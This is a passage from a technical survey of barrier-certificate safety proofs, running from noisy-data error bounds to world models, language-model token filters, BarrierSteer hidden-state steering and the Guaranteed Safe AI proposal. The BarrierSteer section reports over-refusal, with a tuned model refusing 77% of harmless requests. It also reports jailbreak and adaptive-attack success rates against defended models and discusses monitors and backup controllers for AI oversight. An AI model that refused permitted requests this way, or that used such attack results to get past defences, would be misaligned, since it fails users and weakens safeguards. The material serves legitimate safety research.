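A designer who learns the dynamics from noisy data faces the same choice earlier, when bounding the model's error. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) derives a deterministic bound and a high-probability bound for the same model, then uses each in a stochastic certificate. The paper assumes bounded noise because a physical system cannot travel an infinite distance in one step.

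As in the kernel regression bounds by Maddalena and colleagues, one part of each bound depends on an assumed limit on the function's norm, and the rest covers the noise. The two bounds differ only in how they treat the noise:

- The deterministic bound assumes that every measurement is wrong by the full noise limit, in whichever direction does the most harm.
- The high-probability bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which takes into account that independent errors with mean zero tend to cancel.

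For example, suppose the prediction at some state is a plain average of 100 measurements, each with a noise limit of 0.1. The noise can shift this average by 0.1 in the worst case, but by at most 0.027 with 95% probability. With 1,000 measurements, the worst-case bound is still 0.1, while the 95% bound falls to 0.009.

If the sensor always reads 0.1 too high, only the first number is correct. Reed and colleagues note that assuming a mean of zero loses no generality, since any constant bias can count as part of the unknown function. This works for a steady wind, which moves the drone, but not for a bias in the sensor, because the certificate would then describe the readings instead of the drone's position.

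In tests on a five-variable car model, using a kernel that included a trained neural network, the error averaged 0.06, the high-probability bound 0.40 and the deterministic bound 1.43. The table shows the effect on the proven probability of safety for an inverted pendulum and a four-variable linear system. The older deterministic bound is by Hashimoto and colleagues. The ten-step values follow from the value of c listed for each certificate.

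| Bound on model error | Pendulum, 1 step | Pendulum, 10 steps | Linear, 1 step | Linear, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-probability (95% confidence) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Deterministic | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Older deterministic | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The tighter bounds also shortened the search for the linear system's certificate, which took about 8 minutes with the high-probability bound, 48 minutes with the new deterministic one, and 3 hours 40 minutes with the older one.

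Over a single step, the advantage in the first row is smaller than it looks. The designer accepts a 5% chance that the data were misleading, compared with a 7.7% chance of failure in the second row and no doubt about the data. Over ten steps, the 5% stays the same because that risk applies only once, to the data, while the failure chance in the second row grows to 77%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% makes the noise part of the bound only 1.6 times as large.

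However, the proof does not fully support the 95%. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each state separately, whereas a certificate needs a uniform bound, meaning one that holds for all states at once. Reed and colleagues take the largest bound in each region and call the result uniform, but this only makes the bound equally wide throughout the region. A grid argument like the one by Teutsch and colleagues could make the bound uniform, though it would also make it wider.

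### A probability held with a confidence

The guarantee in the first row of that table combines a safety probability with the confidence in it. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) aims for such a guarantee when neither the dynamics nor the noise distribution is known. Its program uses pairs of a state and its next state to compute a bound 1 − ρ on the probability of safety, and this bound holds with confidence 1 − β.

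The probability that a certificate is false can be added to the probability of failure it allows. If a certificate is false with probability at most 0.1% and otherwise allows 4.9% of runs to fail, a designer who collects new data and then makes one run has at most a 5% chance of a bad outcome. This sum can be misleading for a fleet. If a thousand vehicles each make one run under the same certificate, the 4.9% typically means separate failures in up to about 49 of them, but the 0.1% is a chance that the guarantee is false for every vehicle at once.

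Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, question a step in the proof by Salamati and colleagues. The program estimates the expected next value of B by averaging over samples. For a function fixed in advance, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a large error in that average. But the program chooses B after seeing the samples, so it may pick a function whose average happens to be too low. If each of 1,000 candidates independently had a 1% chance of a misleading average, at least one of the averages would almost certainly be misleading. Wu and colleagues write that the step needs further justification, which is a weaker claim than that the result is false.

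### Worst-case and sampled certificates on the same systems

Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known but the distribution of the disturbance is not. One of their methods starts from a worst-case certificate but imposes the barrier condition only for disturbances in a random sample. By the scenario theorem, with confidence 1 − β, a new disturbance violates the condition with probability at most r from any given state. The system therefore stays in the certified set for k steps with probability at least (1 − r)ᵏ.

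In the first example, the safe set is a disc and the disturbance lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The table compares the worst-case certificate with three sampled certificates, each with 99.9% confidence.

| Certificate | Certified share of the disc | Proven safety over five steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 45% | Certain, for all time | 4 |
| Sampled, r = 0.01 | 65% | 95% | 463 |
| Sampled, r = 0.1 | 69% | 59% | 10 |
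| Sampled, r = 0.5 | 86% | 3% | 3.5 |

The worst-case set is small because the proof has to allow for a disturbance of more than six standard deviations at every step, where the standard deviation is only 0.094. The proof also needed a polynomial of degree 8, while the sampled certificates in the table appear to use degree 4.

The sampled certificates cover more states, but the probability of safety they prove falls quickly as the horizon grows. With r = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. To prove a 95% probability of safety over 1,000 steps, the designer would need r = 0.00005, which takes about 850,000 samples instead of 4,400. The program has one constraint per sample, so this would probably be impractical.

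In the second example, a predator–prey model, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.15 and lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case method found no certificate at any degree, at least partly because of the worst-case requirement itself. Near the model's rest point, a disturbance that stays at −1 multiplies one of the variables by about −1.5 at every step. This drives the state out of the disc from almost any nearby start, so no worst-case proof could cover those starting states. But a long run of such extreme disturbances is too unlikely to matter much in practice. The sampled method with r = 0.1 certified 73% of the disc at degree 6.

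The third example, a jet engine model, has a uniform disturbance, so values near the extremes are common. Sampling did not help here, since even r = 0.99 gave an empty set. A stochastic certificate still worked, because it averages over disturbances instead of requiring the condition to hold for almost all of them. Its bound on the probability of safety fell by about 4.8 percentage points per step, compared with 3.8 when the distribution was known.

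The difference of one percentage point is the margin that Wu and colleagues add for error in the sample average. This loss is modest over one step, which is all their theorem for this method covers, but it would be large over a hundred steps if the theorem could be extended that far. For the stochastic certificates in the first example, their formula requires more than 20 million samples for a margin of 0.01, and a hundred times as many to reduce it to 0.001. The optimisation itself took only about a second, because the average goes into a single constraint.

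### Which conditions favour which method

| | Worst-case certificate | Probability bound |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the error | A valid limit on its size | A distribution, or valid facts about its mean, variance or tails |
| Horizon | Unlimited | Usually a fixed number of steps, with a weaker bound for each extra step |
| Rare large errors | One error above the limit voids the proof | Allowed, if the assumed tails are right |
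| Adversarial or biased errors | Covered up to the limit | Covered only if the condition includes the worst bias |
| Conservatism | High if the limit is far above typical errors; may certify nothing | Depends on the certificate: 14% or less than one in a trillion for the same drone |
| Data | Samples can refute the limit but not prove it | Samples show the mean and variance well but rare events poorly |
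| Computation | The condition must hold for all errors, which may mean checking only the extremes | The program must also calculate or bound an expected value |

An engineer can start by comparing the largest possible error with the largest error the system can absorb. The drone can absorb an error of 0.5 because it halves its offset at each step. If the engineer can show that the error is always smaller than that, a worst-case proof is simple and holds for all time, and a probability bound adds nothing. The system x⁺ = 0.99x + d is guaranteed to stay within |x| ≤ 1 only if |d| never exceeds 0.01, so for larger errors the engineer has to accept either a bigger set or a probability bound.

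Worst-case methods are better when errors may persist or when someone may cause them deliberately. Worn parts, sensor bias and most modelling mistakes produce persistent errors, which tend to push in the same direction whenever the machine is in the same state. Worst-case methods also suit machines that run for years, because the guarantee does not weaken with time.

Probability bounds are the better choice when the errors vary independently and the extremes are far from typical values, as in the predator–prey model. They also require a horizon short enough for the bound to remain useful, and some data on the tails, because ten thousand measurements in calm air are little evidence of how gusts behave if they occur once in a million steps.

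Many machines have both bias and random noise. For those, the combined method used for the drone seems the most sensible, since it sets a worst-case limit on the bias and models the remaining noise with a distribution. The certificates by Reed and colleagues have this structure because they require the stochastic condition to hold for every model within the error bound.

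## Do these guarantees carry over to learned world models and language models?

Engineers can measure the state of a cart or drone and at least approximate its dynamics with equations. Researchers have also applied barrier conditions to camera images and text, where neural networks supply the state, the dynamics or the safe set. Others have proposed seeking similar proofs for much more capable AI systems. In each case, the strength of the guarantee depends on whether an error bound exists and whether it is proven, conditional, high-probability or only measured.

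### Certificates for camera images

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how a machine's surroundings will respond to its actions. Many world models work in a *latent space*. A neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next list. In *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, Anand and Kolathaya (2025) train a barrier function and a controller on such a model.

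The encoder turns each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches with 384 numbers each, and these roughly 98,000 numbers serve as the latent state. A transformer, a type of neural network, models the dynamics. It was trained on 50,000 steps with random actions to predict the next latent state from the last three. Images labelled safe or unsafe stand in for the two sets. The training loss penalises values of B above 0 on safe images, values below 0 on unsafe ones, and any rise in B from a latent state to the predicted next one.

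Anand and Kolathaya state that their method gives no formal guarantee and only encourages safer behaviour, so their B is still a candidate. A proof about the real system would have to establish three facts:

1. At every latent state that an image can produce, the model's prediction lowers B by at least Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of B.
2. The encoding of the next real image is always within ε of the prediction.
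3. B is above 0 on every image of an unsafe state.

Training checks the first condition only at samples and without the margin, although the paper claims that its loss enforces the condition even when the latent dynamics have errors. Training only measures the prediction error, and only on recorded steps. The third condition seems to fail even on the samples, since the paper reports a low but nonzero rate of misclassified points for its pendulum.

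Proving the first condition alone would not be enough, because the proof would cover the latent model but not the pendulum. The probability bounds for neural network models with known noise have the same limitation, since they treat the network as the true system.

The encoder can also discard information that matters for safety. If it gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same numbers, no function of those numbers can separate them. For example, a pendulum at rest in the upright position looks the same in a single picture as one swinging through that position at 3 radians per second, but only the first is safe. Anand and Kolathaya therefore use several successive frames.

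A grid over the latent space would be too large to check, because even with two points per axis, the number of points would have about 29,600 digits. In a simulator, an engineer could instead put the grid over the pendulum's angle and speed, render the pictures for each point and the step after it, and check B on both. That proof would need only a Lipschitz constant for the whole chain from angle and speed to picture to B, not the latent model. Lighting, dirt and background also affect the picture from a real camera, and nobody can list every such influence.

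The tests do not establish whether the controllers are safe. For the pendulum, Anand and Kolathaya present runs that start in the unsafe region and reach the safe one, which shows recovery but does not show that runs starting in the safe region stay there. For a car that has to drive around an obstacle, they compare its paths with those of a simple reference controller but give no collision rate.

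The car's labels may be impossible to satisfy. The car moves at speed 1, and the unsafe square extends 0.7 from the centre. Every state outside a larger square, which extends 0.9 from the centre, is labelled safe whatever the car's heading. A car that has just reached the larger square and is heading straight for the smaller one has a distance of 0.2 in which to turn, so it needs a turn rate of at least 5 radians per unit of time. The paper gives no limit on the turn rate. If the limit is below 5, some states labelled safe lead unavoidably to unsafe ones, and no certificate can exist for these labels.

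### Filtering a language model's next word

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the input. The dynamics add the token to the text, so the model of the dynamics has no error.

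Their aim is to keep the text positive in tone. The function h comes from a separate neural network that scores text as positive, neutral or negative, and equals the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter allows a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ γ·h(text),

where γ is between 0 and 1. This is the discrete-time barrier condition with γ = 1 − a. If h is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, for example, the next text must score at least 0.2. The filter sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other way of meeting the condition changes the model's probabilities less, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

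This gives a deterministic guarantee that h stays at or above 0, provided that it starts there and the filter always finds an allowed token. Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that an allowed token always exists, so h is only a candidate control barrier function. Their algorithm checks tokens from most to least likely until it has found 30 allowed ones, and does not specify what happens if there are fewer.

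They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with 50 openings from Reddit posts. They chose positive openings for which the unfiltered model's continuations were not positive. Another language model then rated the results, with higher ratings for better results.

| Setting | Blocked tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
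| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

With γ = 0, the filter only blocks tokens that would make h negative. Values of γ between 0 and 1 did little better than this simple rule, so the tests give no clear evidence that the barrier condition adds anything. With γ = 1, h can never fall, and positiveness rises sharply. But one of these texts ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa", which scores well but isn't good writing.

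The weak point is the safe set, which is defined by the classifier's score rather than the tone a reader would perceive. Miyaoka and Inoue warn that the classifier learned from complete texts and may misjudge fragments such as "It is a", and nobody has bounded how often or how badly it is wrong.

The filter can also block a sentence that starts badly but ends well. A second version therefore generates three tokens at a time and checks h only after each group. This allows h to be negative between checks, as it can be for a cart between a digital controller's samples. All of the resulting texts were positive, compared with 70% for an unconstrained method that picks the better of two candidates. With five candidates, that method also reached 100%.

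### Steering a language model's hidden states

As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply a barrier condition to these numbers. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

1. It records the hidden states at one layer while the language model processes answers labelled safe or unsafe. Every token in an unsafe answer gets the label "unsafe", including harmless opening words.
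2. It trains a small neural network h to be at least 0 on the safe hidden states and negative on the unsafe ones.
3. While the language model writes, it checks each new hidden state. If h is negative there, it replaces the hidden state with a corrected one.

The correction treats the change u from the previous hidden state to the new one as the input, and makes the smallest adjustment that satisfies ∇h·u ≥ −a·h, where a is 0.01 by default. If the previous hidden state was on the safe side, the correction cancels the movement towards the unsafe side. If it was already on the unsafe side, the violation only has to shrink by 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

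The accompanying theorem is local. It assumes that a linear approximation describes the hidden state's movement well over one step, but it does not bound the approximation's error. The language model itself computes the next hidden state, and there is no bound on how far that state can move. There is therefore no ε from which to build a guarantee for a whole answer.

Tran and colleagues used 320 harmful behaviours for training and 80 others for testing. They used nine kinds of attack (ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers) in both training and testing. They used a tenth only in testing, an adaptive attack that searches for weaknesses in the defended model. The table shows percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

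| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The reduction is large, and the correction takes only about 2.4 milliseconds per token. But such tests do not support a worst-case claim, as the Gemma results show. No known attack succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time, with wide variation between training runs. A larger value of a helps against the adaptive attack but makes the model much less useful. For Qwen, a = 1 cuts the attack's success rate to 3%, but the model then refuses 77% of harmless requests and its score on a general-knowledge test falls from 56% to 38%.

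The paper also says that BarrierSteer maintains performance in mathematics. This is roughly true for three of the models, but Qwen's score on school-level problems fell from 25% to 13%. Three other steering methods produced almost the same drop, so the barrier condition itself may not be the cause.

BarrierSteer can combine several barriers into one smooth function that is never above the smallest of them. Keeping this function at or above 0 therefore keeps every barrier at or above 0. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on different kinds of harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and to 0.9% with all 14.

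An automated classifier labelled the harmful answers in these tests, and the paper cites the same classifier as a possible source of training labels. If it supplied them, the results partly measure how well BarrierSteer reproduces that classifier's labels. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers matching the intended meaning of safety, and that the guarantees do not cover the generated text in the worst case. A full proof would have to show that h is negative for every harmful text, but no formula defines harm, so the error in h can only be measured.

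### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be any mathematical description, including one written by hand.

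Barrier certificates already have this structure. The dynamics are the world model, the unsafe set gives the specification, and a sum-of-squares program or SMT solver is the verifier. The proposal extends this structure to much harder problems, such as medical diagnosis, household robots, and checking whether a DNA sequence could help someone make a pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, like the latent model of the pendulum, is at level 1 of 5 for world models. Level 3 requires experts to audit the model fully, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. For verifiers, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9 of 10, so both deterministic and stochastic barrier certificates can qualify. A level 9 proof based on a level 1 world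 model would still provide no reliable guarantee about the real world.

They also give a simple way to account for an imperfect model. Suppose a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step. The real system should then be safe for those n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. This bound falls as n grows, and reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires q to be at most about one in 100,000.

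The formula assumes that the model's probability of error at each step is at most q, even when it has been right at all earlier steps. Without that assumption, the proven probability is only 1 − qn, which is zero over 1,000 steps if q is 0.001. Finding q is the larger difficulty. Repeated measurements can help estimate it for a noisy sensor, but no data set gives the probability that a model of the human body has left out something important.

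### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

Critics argue that physical and social systems are too complex for strong proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, collects their objections. One critic writes that the proofs will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Another objection is that predictions need detailed data on starting conditions, which nobody will have. The critics also point out that when engineers verified a Mars lander's software, their proof did not cover the landing itself.

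The reply's main answer is that an inexact model can still support a proof if it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. This is the same principle as a proven error bound. It also answers the objection about starting conditions, because a barrier certificate covers a whole set of initial states.

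The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that an imperfect model can never support a guarantee about the real world. But the reply does not show how to prove that a model of a body, a market or a crowd allows for everything that might happen. Its example is a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation. The engineers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but by the reply's own account the approximation has no certified error bound.

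A model can also allow for so many possibilities that the proof becomes useless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a pedestrian 1 m from a car's lane may step towards it at up to 2 m/s at any moment. The pedestrian could reach the lane in half a second, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² must drive no faster than 2.5 m/s to be sure of stopping first. The car can go faster if the model assumes that people look before they step out, but observations can refute that assumption and can't prove it.

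The reply proposes a monitor for cases where the model may be wrong. The monitor compares predictions with observations and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. This helps only if the backup can still keep the system safe at that point. If the cart with inaccurate brakes starts braking only at its expected stopping distance, the monitor detects the fault too late. Braking gently from farther away would probably reveal the fault in time.

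A backup also makes the proof easier, because engineers can leave the complicated controller unverified and prove only that the backup can always take over. The cart's safety filter works this way. Bounding the error of a braking manoeuvre is much easier than bounding the error of a model of city traffic. But some actions have no equivalent of braking. For example, a backup controller can't recall instructions for making a pathogen once an AI system has published them.

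Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans are possible, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too, because such systems would need accurate predictions. This is some reason to expect good predictions, but not proven error bounds. A plan can succeed if the model is right about the events along one path, while a safety proof needs a valid error bound at every state the system might reach.

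They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to do the research, although making an assumption explicit does not turn it into a proven bound. They claim only that the approach deserves serious investment.

### A programme that starts with software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has also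 moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write models and proofs, because AI has advanced faster than expected.

These tools should handle certificates such as barrier functions and supermartingales. Ammann expects AI to find the certificates, which is the hard part, and a small, trusted program to check them, so nobody has to trust the AI. Counterexample-guided synthesis already divides the work this way. People still have to examine the specification and the assumptions, because the checker cannot verify that the model describes the real system.

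The first applications are in cybersecurity, which Ammann chose for its urgency and its potential for progress. Error bounds are also easiest to establish there, because the state is the contents of a computer's memory and the program's instructions define the dynamics exactly. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. The proof still assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

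The programme's later targets are energy grids, transport and medical devices. Engineers can derive error bounds for parts of these systems from physics and component limits, so the guarantees would hold only if those limits are correct. For scientific models of ecosystems, epidemics or economies, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency proof can expose contradictions in a model, but it doesn't bound the error in the model's predictions.
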